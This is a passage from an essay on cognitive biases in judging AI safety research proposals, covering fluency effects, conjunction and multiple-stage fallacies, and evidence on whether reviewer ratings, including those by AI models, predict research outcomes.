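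People can learn to distrust statements that are easy to process if they get feedback. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which Unkelbach showed people statements that were obviously true or obviously false, with all the false ones in easy-to-read colours. Afterwards, the participants treated ease as a sign of falsehood, even when it came from repetition instead of colour. Evaluators of safety agendas might learn a similar lesson if fluent proposals failed unusually often and they could see it happen, but they rarely find out soon enough whether a proposal has failed.

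### Experts and high stakes

Ye and colleagues cite studies in which repetition made statements seem truer even when people knew the relevant facts, and when they were rewarded for accuracy. In the experiments on climate claims, repetition made sceptical statements seem truer even to people who accepted climate science. Repetition did not reliably have this effect on extremely implausible statements.

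Expertise helps people resist irrelevant explanations, but mainly in their own field. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) tested 580 people with graduate-level training in six sciences and philosophy, and found that scientists were still susceptible outside their field. Väth and colleagues also found that experts were no better overall than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some people with years of academic experience gave two or three points out of three to explanations that only restated the result.

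This is a problem for AI safety because its agendas draw on such different subjects. An expert on the internals of language models may spot an empty claim about them immediately, but be as easily impressed as any other outsider by a proposal that uses complexity theory or international law. Arb Research's reviewers specialize in almost none of the agendas they cover, so they are usually outsiders.

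None of these experiments tested people who evaluate safety agendas. Most participants were students or online volunteers who spent seconds or minutes on each judgment and had little at stake. A grant panel has more time, can argue about a proposal, and may have to defend its decision. Those conditions could weaken the effects, though a panel whose members have all read the same persuasive summary could reinforce them.

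Even a small bias could matter when many applicants compete for few grants. The UK's Alignment Project funded 60 of about 800 applications, or 7.5%. Suppose scores followed a bell curve and the top 7.5% received grants. In laboratory studies, the average effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations. If familiarity raised one otherwise typical applicant's score by that much, their chance of a grant would rise from 7.5% to about 14%. If the boost were 0.09 standard deviations, as in the experiments on agreement with neuroscience explanations, their chance would rise to about 9%.

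## How the probability of a long causal chain is misjudged, in both directions

Even an evaluator who isn't swayed by good writing has to judge how likely it is that every link in a story will hold. The conjunction fallacy can lead them to overestimate that probability, and the multiple-stage fallacy can lead them to underestimate it.

### Adding a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

The probability that A and B both happen can't be higher than the probability that A happens, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. If link 5, developers adopting debate, has a 30% chance of happening, the whole six-link story has at most a 30% chance, however strong the other links are.

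People often make the mistake of judging two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a single, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. Expertise gave little protection, as 103 practising doctors made the same mistake in an average of 91% of direct comparisons when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms.

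Adding an event to a forecast can make it seem more likely, even to professionals. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

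Reading a scenario can be a good reason to change an estimate. A forecaster who had forgotten about Poland might rightly have raised the probability of a break. But that higher probability covers a break by any route, so a break by way of Poland must be less likely. Similarly, a story about debate might teach an evaluator that AI risk is easier to reduce than they thought, without making it likely that all six links hold.

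Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Evaluators are usually in the same position, since they read a proposal with its story attached and have no version without the story to compare it with.

Much of the overestimation comes from the causal link between the claims. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey of men in British Columbia had included a Mr F., chosen at random. Asked which was more probable, 58% wrongly chose "has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "has had a heart attack". When the researchers paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G. for another 90 students, only 29% made the error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally ask how likely the effect is given the cause, and that the answer raises their estimate of the probability of both. An evaluator may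 do this by asking whether risk would fall if debate made models truthful. The answer may well be yes, but it leaves out the probability that debate makes models truthful.

Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students considered a businessman under police investigation, and 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" as more likely than "is a drug addict". When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive tends to have this effect when it is reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious. A good path-to-impact story often supplies a mechanism with these qualities.

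### Scenarios favour plans

Tversky and Kahneman also warned against using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which are easy to picture. It can fail in many ways that are each unlikely, so no single failure makes a convincing scenario. Suppose a plan has 20 independent ways to fail, each with a 5% chance. An evaluator could reasonably call each one improbable, but the plan has only a 36% chance of avoiding them all.

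Some companies pay consultants to guide managers through several possible futures, hoping to make them less sure of any one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, tried this on political experts, who imagined possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results in *Mind Wide Open*. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for things that never happened. The exercise harmed the judgment of open-minded specialists in the subject most, although open-minded experts usually forecast better than those attached to one big theory.

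Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with a big theory were more likely to reject the idea that events they could already explain had nearly turned out differently. On a grant panel, a committed theorist may therefore be unable to imagine a favoured story failing, while an open-minded specialist may find too many stories plausible.

Tetlock still saw a use for scenarios. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reports a proposal by Tetlock and Peter Scoblic to pair each scenario with questions that forecasters can answer early, so that people can tell which future is emerging. For debate, one such question might be whether any AI company will use it to train a released model by a given date.

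### Is it really a fallacy?

Some psychologists think people in these experiments are sensibly answering a different question. Next to "bank teller and feminist", for instance, "bank teller" might seem to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore asked 119 people to rate each statement from 1 to 9, which gives them no reason to read "bank teller" that way, and 82% still rated "bank teller and feminist" higher.

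The conjunction error may also come from the word "and", since "bank tellers and feminists" can mean the two groups added together. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested this in a preregistered replication with 1,032 people. They found the Linda effect again, and ambiguity didn't explain it. However, a similar problem about a man called James produced no effect, so the error depends on the material. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they designed their problems to provoke mistakes, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how often evaluators make them.

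*Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2018) goes further and argues that the conjunction rule doesn't apply to most everyday judgments. It says that people who hear about a real person expect to learn something new from the answer, and choose the answer that would surprise them least. The researchers gave 191 computer science students either a description of Linda or a version in which a database filter had happened to return her record. With the description, 64% chose the pair, compared with 39% with the database version.

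Wording clearly matters, but this defence doesn't help a funder. Maguire and colleagues accept that a bet on two things can't pay out as often as a bet on one of them. They reply that people don't bet when others may know more than they do. But funders do make such bets, because applicants nearly always know more about their own agenda.

The argument also fits poorly with one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which nobody had private information. They offered 125 students $25 if the colour sequence they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% bet on the longer, which had a more typical share of green.

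Paying people for correct answers helps a little. Across experiments with 3,276 participants, about 45% answered correctly without payment and 55% with it. The pooled odds ratio was 1.40, where 1 would mean no effect. Larger payments worked no better than smaller ones.

In *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence*, Shogenji and Jönsson (2019) propose that coherence explains the error both for Linda, where the extra detail fits the description, and for Mr F., where it fits the other claim. Suppose that 8% of men have had a heart attack, 30% are over 55, and 6% are both (invented figures). The pair scores 2.5 on Shogenji's measure of coherence, which means the claims fit together well, but it is still less probable than the heart attack alone. If people respond to fit in this way, an author who adds a well-fitting link to a story will raise readers' estimates while lowering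 the story's true probability.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The obvious protection is to list the steps, give each a probability and multiply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued in 2016 that this often produces numbers that are far too small. He called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and divided it into three parts:

- People multiply the chance of each step judged on its own, when they should assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Even those who know this rarely change their estimates enough.
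- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat optional steps as necessary.
- They avoid extreme probabilities. If nobody dares to put a step above 80%, a ten-step story can never get more than 11%, and a motivated sceptic can always add more steps.

Yudkowsky's main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which makes the chance of surviving all six 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. To reach 74%, a forecaster would need to give the last two stages about 90% and 80%, and those estimates would have sounded reckless the previous summer.

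Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't refute a 2% forecast, since such events should happen one time in fifty, but Silver later judged the number too low. In a review quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low, while 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he also admitted the early forecasts had not come from a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed about the missing model and added that the data had pointed to Trump for a long time. Raising the probability of each stage from 50% to 70% would have been enough to bring the forecast to 12%, inside the range that Silver later defended.

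An experiment on American elections supports Yudkowsky's point that people don't adjust enough when they imagine earlier steps succeeding. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) asked 60 Princeton students for the chance that Bill Clinton had won, or in some rounds lost, a particular swing state in 1992. The average answer was 51% among students with no other information, 53% among those told to suppose that Clinton had the same result in another state, and 64% among those who watched the experimenter look up that other result. The two states had gone the same way in about 60% of the pairs, so the students who only supposed a result had adjusted their estimates too little.

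Each group had only 20 students, and guessing old election results is very different from judging research. Still, an evaluator of debate faces the same difficulty at link 4. They have to assume that debate has already made models more truthful, but may give almost the same probability as they would without that assumption.

### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky also criticized a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied many probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a simulated brain would be too expensive, because a world that could scan frozen brains would probably have very cheap computers. He added that he saw only one serious route to revival and had wanted cryonics to work.

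Kaufman accepted some of the criticism. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully believe in them, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He later corrected his first version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

That last mistake closely resembles the one Tetlock's experts made. In both cases, people split something into small pieces and gave each piece too much probability, and the direction of the error depended on what they split. Tetlock's experts split the possible futures of a country, which made every future look too likely, while Kaufman split the ways cryonics could fail, which made success look too unlikely.

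The multiplication itself is sound. For four steps, the exact rule is

> P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the steps gives the right answer if those probabilities are right and every step is necessary. Kaufman pointed out that businesses use this method successfully to predict how many people will complete every stage of a purchase. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in Tetlock's forecasting project recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

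Neither example is much like an untried safety agenda. A shop can measure each conditional probability directly by counting how many of last month's visitors put something in their basket and how many of those paid. The steps in the debate story will happen once, if at all. Kaufman's request for more examples of the method succeeding or failing is fair, because two cases chosen by a critic can't show how often the method fails. The evidence that people overrate detailed scenarios is much stronger than the evidence that multiplying makes them underrate long chains.

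### Six links at 70%

In the debate story earlier, each of the six links had a 70% chance of holding if the previous links held, so the whole story had about a 12% chance. If an evaluator instead estimates 70% for each link without assuming that the previous ones held, 12% is right only if the links are independent.

Now suppose the links depend on a shared condition, such as whether today's training methods can reliably shape what a model is trying to do. If they can, each link has a 95% chance of holding, and if they can't, each has a 45% chance. The evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, so each link judged alone still has a 70% chance. But the whole story has a 74% chance if the methods can do this and just under 1% if they can't, which averages to 37%.

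The multiplication rule gives the same answer if the evaluator updates after each link. If link 1 holds, the good case becomes more likely, which raises the chance of link 2, and so on.

| Link | Judged alone | Given that the earlier links hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The truthful side wins more often | 70% | 70% |
| 2. It still wins when debaters far exceed the judge | 70% | 79% |
| 3. Training makes models more truthful | 70% | 86% |
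| 4. Truthfulness carries over to unchecked tasks | 70% | 90% |
| 5. Developers adopt the method | 70% | 93% |
| 6. The method is ready in time | 70% | 94% |
| All six | 12% | 37% |

If the probabilities in the right-hand column are correct, an evaluator who assigns 70% to every link will underestimate the story's probability by a factor of three. To avoid this, they would have to assign 90% or more to each of the last three links, which feels overconfident to anyone who doubts the story as a whole.

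Assuming that all six links share this condition is probably too generous to the debate agenda. The way training works may well affect the first four links, but adoption and timing also depend on costs, competition and politics. If only the first four links share the condition and the last two stay at 70%, the total is 21%. Success at one link can also make a later one less likely. If debate made models truthful only through very expensive training, developers would be less willing to use it. If that lowered the chance of adoption to 50%, the total would fall to 15%.

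Other routes to impact raise an agenda's chance of success without making the original story more probable. Suppose researchers could also use debate to check the answers of finished models, and that this plan has six links, each 70% likely to hold. If the two plans are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 22%. If they share their first three links, it is 19%. An evaluator judging whether the agenda will work needs this combined figure, because the 12% is only the chance that it works in the way the applicant described.

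### When to split a story

Splitting helps most when an evaluator has only an overall impression of a persuasive narrative. In another version of the heart-attack question, Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages, and 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When students first had to estimate the share of men over 55, only 31% made the error. The error rate was 25% when students were asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, and 11% when both changes were made. General practice with probabilities seems to help too. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate.

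An evaluator of debate could use both prompts by asking, for each link, in how many of 100 similar cases it would hold. The lowest answer is an upper limit on the probability of the whole story, even if the other estimates are poor.

The product of all the estimates deserves less trust, especially when the links share a cause, other routes exist or the list is long. One check is to merge neighbouring links and estimate again. Merging reduces the debate story to three links: truthful debaters win even when they are far more capable than the judge, training on debates produces truthfulness that carries over to unchecked tasks, and developers adopt the method in time. Someone who gives each of these links a 70% chance gets 34% overall, compared with 12% for six links at 70%. To be consistent with the longer list, they would have to give each merged link 49%. If that seems too low, at least one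 estimate in the longer list was too low.

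## Do ratings of proposals predict what the research achieves?

Merging links can make an evaluator's estimates consistent, but it can't show whether they are accurate. To test accuracy, someone has to carry out both low-rated and high-rated proposals, then compare the ratings with the results. Funders rarely do this because it means paying for work they expect to fail.

### Forty-three ideas, carried out

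The closest thing to such a test comes from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Researchers at Stanford University had experts write ideas for new prompting methods, ways of wording or sequencing the instructions people give a language model. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea gave the AI's ideas higher scores. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested how well the ideas worked in practice.

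The study recruited 43 researchers, asked which topics each preferred, and randomly assigned each an idea from those topics so that nobody could pick the most promising one. Experts had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24. The researchers had three months to carry out their projects and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

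| | Average before (out of 10) | Average after (out of 10) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas: novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | -0.02 |
| AI ideas: excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | -0.32 |
| AI ideas: effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| AI ideas: overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | -0.09 |
| Human ideas: novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | -0.08 |
| Human ideas: excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Human ideas: effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 0.02 |
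| Human ideas: overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI's ideas more than a point higher than the human ones for expected effectiveness. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored lower than the human ones, although with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. The fall in the AI ideas' scores is unlikely to be due to chance.

The correlations matter more to someone choosing between proposals. Reviewers were right about how effective the human ideas would be on average, but their scores barely predicted which ones would do well. The correlation for the AI's ideas was higher but still small, at 0.17. With a correlation of that size, if scores and results both followed bell curves, someone who always chose the higher-scoring of two ideas would pick the more effective one about 55% of the time.

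With 24 projects, however, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation from about -0.25 to 0.54. The ratings may therefore have been moderately useful, but they are unlikely to have been very accurate.

Si and colleagues also compared the reviewers' comments. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and judged how good the paper would then be. One wrote of an idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once results existed, nearly all the reviewers discussed them. They also noticed problems that hardly anyone had raised before, such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with established methods.

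Some proposals had been rated higher for including work that was too expensive to do. One AI-generated idea proposed having native speakers and cultural experts judge a model's answers, which excited a reviewer. The researcher who carried it out used another language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer called the lack of human judgment a weakness. This happened to six of the AI's ideas, but even when Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

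The study is limited evidence about safety agendas. It covers only prompting methods, and newer models may write better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Reviewers scored whole ideas, so we don't know whether a separate score for coherence would have predicted the results better. The outcome also follows much more directly from the proposal than a fall in AI risk would. A prompting method has to outperform other methods in an experiment within three months, which is comparable to testing only link 1 of the debate story.

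Originality may be a particularly poor guide to what research achieves. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark on which AI agents invented methods for seven machine-learning competitions. Ratings of the methods' innovativeness had almost no correlation with their performance (-0.06).

### Safety researchers disagree about proposals

Evaluators who disagree about which of two proposals is better can't both be right. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often AI safety researchers disagree in this way. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them. Four researchers read each proposal.

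Researchers working alone agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, they agreed with researchers outside the pair on 49% of all judgments, so discussion by itself didn't increase agreement. Agreement was 68% for judgments that the scorer felt strongly confident about.

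How often evaluators agree gives a rough idea of how accurate they could be. Two equally good evaluators who make independent mistakes would agree 53% of the time if each were right about 62% of the time, and 68% of the time if each were right about 80% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the same rates of agreement would mean they are less accurate. Nobody carried out the proposals, so researchers who agreed may still have been wrong. The AI system had also filtered its proposals for quality several times, which may have left only small differences between them to judge.

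Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and looked for the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two researchers had different factual expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. A clearer story could prevent many of the misreadings, but it would do much less to resolve the factual disagreements, because only evidence can settle those.

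### Choosing the better of two ideas

Predicting which of two ideas will do better should be easier than predicting how well one will do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that researchers had compared in published experiments. They removed the results from the descriptions and asked people and AI models which method had done better on more of the tests.

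Twenty-five experts judged 45 difficult pairs of methods from their own areas, with five experts voting on each pair. The majority chose the winner 22 times (48.9%), which is no better than guessing, though with only 45 pairs their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raised the figure to 60%, but Wen and colleagues could identify those experts only in hindsight. The experts often chose wrongly when the more mathematically complex method was the worse one.

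Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585. Without this training, leading models did no better than chance. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which the model could not have seen, it chose correctly 21 times. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak evidence.

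Training the model on its own reasoning removed the improvement. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write out its reasoning for pairs in the training set, kept only the reasoning that led to the right answer, and trained the model on that. Its accuracy afterwards was about 48%. They suspect that much of the reasoning was unsound even when the answer was right, because the model's initial accuracy was close to chance.

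Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found something similar with a much smaller model. They counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the winner with the two ideas in either order, so random guessing would score 25%. Trained only on which idea won, the small model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Trained on published papers' explanations of why one method had beaten another, it scored 37.5%.

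Further training that rewarded correct predictions raised that figure to 71.35%. Mule and colleagues did this training in two ways, and both resulting models reached exactly the same accuracy. One explained its predictions coherently, while the other often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was better because it was more recent, when neither description contained a date. So the coherence of a model's explanations didn't indicate how accurate its predictions were. People may differ from models in this, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that the applicant with the best explanation is the best forecaster.

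A large record of past results helped prediction in these studies. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 2,600 experiments on training and running AI models. Giving language models knowledge from past experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of new experiments by 0.27. This could help more than switching models or letting a model reason for longer.

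AI safety has few such records. Researchers could collect results on whether truthful debaters win before a weak judge and use them to predict similar experiments fairly well. But they have no past cases of debaters far more capable than any human judge. Records also help less with unfamiliar subjects. When Mule and colleagues tested their models on subjects other than language, such as predicting the properties of molecules, none scored above 50%.

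### Researchers' forecasts of their own experiments

Applicants usually know more about a proposal than its readers do, so their own confidence might be informative. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this with AI agents in October 2026. Kanke gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven recent papers on language technology. Each model, working either as a single agent or as a team of copies, proposed five small experiments per paper. It set a threshold for each result to pass, stated the probability of passing, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank.

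Kanke measured the forecasts' accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The agents scored 0.192. Using the pass rate from the other papers as the forecast for every experiment scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts contained some information about which experiments would pass.

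But a fresh copy of the same model forecast about as well when it saw only the paper and a short description of each experiment. The agent had searched the literature and worked out the proposals itself, but this didn't measurably improve its forecasts. Kanke notes that the descriptions had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out the experiments, which may explain part of the result. Still, the result gives evaluators some reason to doubt that a proposer's confidence adds much information beyond a detailed plan.

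The agents were less successful at choosing between their experiments. Three AI auditors looked at the results and picked the experiment with the most research value from each set of five. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. However, the agents tended to rank experiments in the order they had written them, and always choosing the one written first worked about as well. The agents' rankings did 3 percentage points better than this rule, but the true difference could be anywhere from 8 points worse to 15 points better.

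Kanke had no human researchers for comparison. The auditors were AI models too. They saw the results before judging value, so they may have favoured experiments that happened to turn out well. The rankings also had no consequences, because every experiment was going to run.

The study also shows how much a success rate depends on who defines success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set strict thresholds, and 25% of their sound experiments passed, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which set easier ones. A funder who compares applicants by how often they reach their stated goals will therefore favour those who choose easy goals. Half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

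### Grants that nobody funded

The largest body of evidence on ratings comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds health research largely in order of reviewers' scores. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even after detailed adjustments for the investigators' backgrounds.

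*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that grants whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average had 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents that built on them, and 19% fewer high-impact papers. These differences are useful to an agency that funds thousands of projects, but they are little help in predicting how any single project will do.

A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, looked again at 102,740 of the grants, all with scores in the best 20%. Within this group, scores predicted productivity only slightly better than guessing, at 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Almost all of the predictive power came from the top 2%. *Research Funding*, an article that argues for awarding some grants by lottery, reports that two smaller studies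 of particular NIH institutes, one of more than 400 renewals and one of 1,492 applications, had also found that scores predicted productivity poorly.

Both analyses can be right, because Li and Agha included grants with a wide range of scores, while Fang and colleagues concentrated on the range in which agencies usually have to decide. A panel may be good at recognising outstanding and weak applications but unable to rank the many good ones in between.

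Neither team could study the applications that the NIH turned down, because without a grant they produced no results. This makes ratings look less informative than they are. Similarly, height would seem to matter little in basketball if we looked only at professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. Suppose that scores and results had a correlation of 0.4 across all applications (an invented figure), and that both followed bell curves. If an agency funded only the best-scoring 20%, the correlation among its grants would be about 0.2.

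Following the rejected applicants wouldn't fully solve the problem. Many would drop the project or do it with less money, so their results would reflect the rejection as well as the quality of the idea. Researchers can avoid this only by carrying out proposals regardless of their ratings, as Kanke and Si et al. did, which costs far less for a prompting experiment than for a clinical study.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of success. A famous scientist may get both good scores and many citations because people know the name. Li and Agha's adjustments reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. Citations are an even worse measure for AI safety, because a widely cited paper may have no effect on risk.

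An AI safety funder that rejects most applications quickly and then spends weeks ranking a shortlist may be putting its effort where ratings are least informative. The UK's Alignment Project, for example, chose 60 grants from a shortlist of 101. If the NIH results carry over, its reviewers' scores were more useful for drawing up the shortlist than for choosing grants from it.

### Does the text of a proposal matter?

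Even when ratings predict results, the predictive information may come from the applicant's record rather than the proposal. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) reports a field experiment in a Dutch Research Council competition for early-career grants of €800,000. A random half of the panellists read each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the others read the CV and a one-paragraph summary. Withholding the full text made no detectable difference to how the panellists ranked the applicants.

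The panellists may have relied mostly on CVs, or a good paragraph may contain nearly everything they would have taken from a full proposal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether reading more would have led to better choices. In AI safety, one paragraph is often long enough for the whole path-to-impact story, so evaluators might be responding to the story and ignoring the pages of detail that could reveal its weak steps.

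Short summaries of research ideas also seem to be of little help in predicting which papers a conference will accept. In *Capability-Aware Early-Stage Research Idea Evaluation*, Jie, Chu and Wang (2026) trained language models on submissions to two leading AI conferences. Given only a paper's title, a model predicted acceptance correctly 58.8% of the time. A three-sentence summary of the idea raised this to 61.3%, and a description of the authors' skills and resources gave 64.2%. The last figure is probably too high, because an AI model inferred the skills from the finished paper, which partly depends on how well the project went.

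### When every applicant has a good story

For about a decade, Britain's research councils required most applicants to write up to two pages on who outside academia might benefit from their research and what they would do to help that happen. This "Pathways to Impact" statement was very close to a path-to-impact story, and the councils required it on a far larger scale than any AI safety funder has tried.

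Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed about 50 academics at one British and one Australian university about writing such statements (*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, 2017). Interviewees described exaggerating the likely effects of their research, and many thought they had to do so to compete for money. An applicant who admitted that the benefits were uncertain would have looked worse than a rival who did not.

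Interviews at two universities can't show how common exaggeration was, and Chubb and Watermeyer did not check whether the statements came true. But the incentive they describe would exist wherever a funder scores impact stories and never checks the results. The funder UK Research and Innovation abolished the separate statements in 2020 but told applicants to treat impact as part of the main case for their research, so research was still judged by its expected benefits.

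Writing a statement used to take time. If careful applicants find a good text easier to produce than careless ones do, a reader can learn something about an applicant from the text, even if its claims are doubtful. AI models have made good texts easy for everyone to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied the effect on an online marketplace for freelance work. Before such models were available, employers strongly preferred applicants who had tailored their letters to the job. Afterwards this preference disappeared.

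Galdin and Silbert also modeled what would happen in the market if employers could learn nothing about workers' ability from their letters. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A funder that has relied on well-written proposals could lose good applicants in the same way, unless it finds another way to judge applicants.

Complex writing was once a weak sign of good work in scientific papers, but in AI-assisted papers it has become a sign of weaker work. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues analysed large collections of papers that scientists had posted online before peer review. Papers with more complex language were more likely to reach a journal later if they showed no signs of AI assistance, but less likely if they did.

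Neither study looked at grant proposals or at coherence, and a model that polishes sentences may not fix a contradiction between two links in the story. But applicants can also ask a model to find and fix such contradictions. As that becomes routine, more of the agendas that fail will have coherent stories, so coherence will be weaker evidence of success.

### AI reviewers that approve too much

Funders who receive many polished applications may want AI models to read them. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a badly designed study before anyone runs it. They took 1,099 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, removed the results, and turned the rest into proposals. The conference's reviewers had given some of the papers high scores for soundness and others low. Twelve models then judged whether each proposal could properly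 test its hypothesis.

On average, the models approved 92% of the strong proposals, but also 74% of the weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, approval rates fell to 36% for strong proposals and 20% for weak ones. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, rejected essentially everything.

The conference reviewers had seen the results, which could have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under the ordinary instructions, the models still approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged weak. Newer models may do better, though in one family of models they tested, larger versions were more likely to approve.

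Suppose that half of all proposals are strong. At these rates, an average model's approval under the ordinary instructions raises the chance that a proposal is strong from 50% to only 55%, while a rejection lowers it to 24%. A funder could reasonably treat a rejection as a reason to look for a flaw, but should pay little attention to an approval.

Models may also favor proposals too much for closely matching what a funder asked for. Baig and colleagues asked models to predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Each proposal answered a question, and the models gave too much weight to how closely it did so, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs where both proposals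 answered the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

AI reviewers can notice severe incoherence. Ho and colleagues took 100 strong proposals and altered them so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions. It was much worse at detecting subtler flaws. A funder could use such a model to catch proposals that plainly contradict themselves. But applicants can run the same check before they apply, and a proposal that passes may still depend on a false link in its path to impact.

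## What happened to safety agendas that had clear stories

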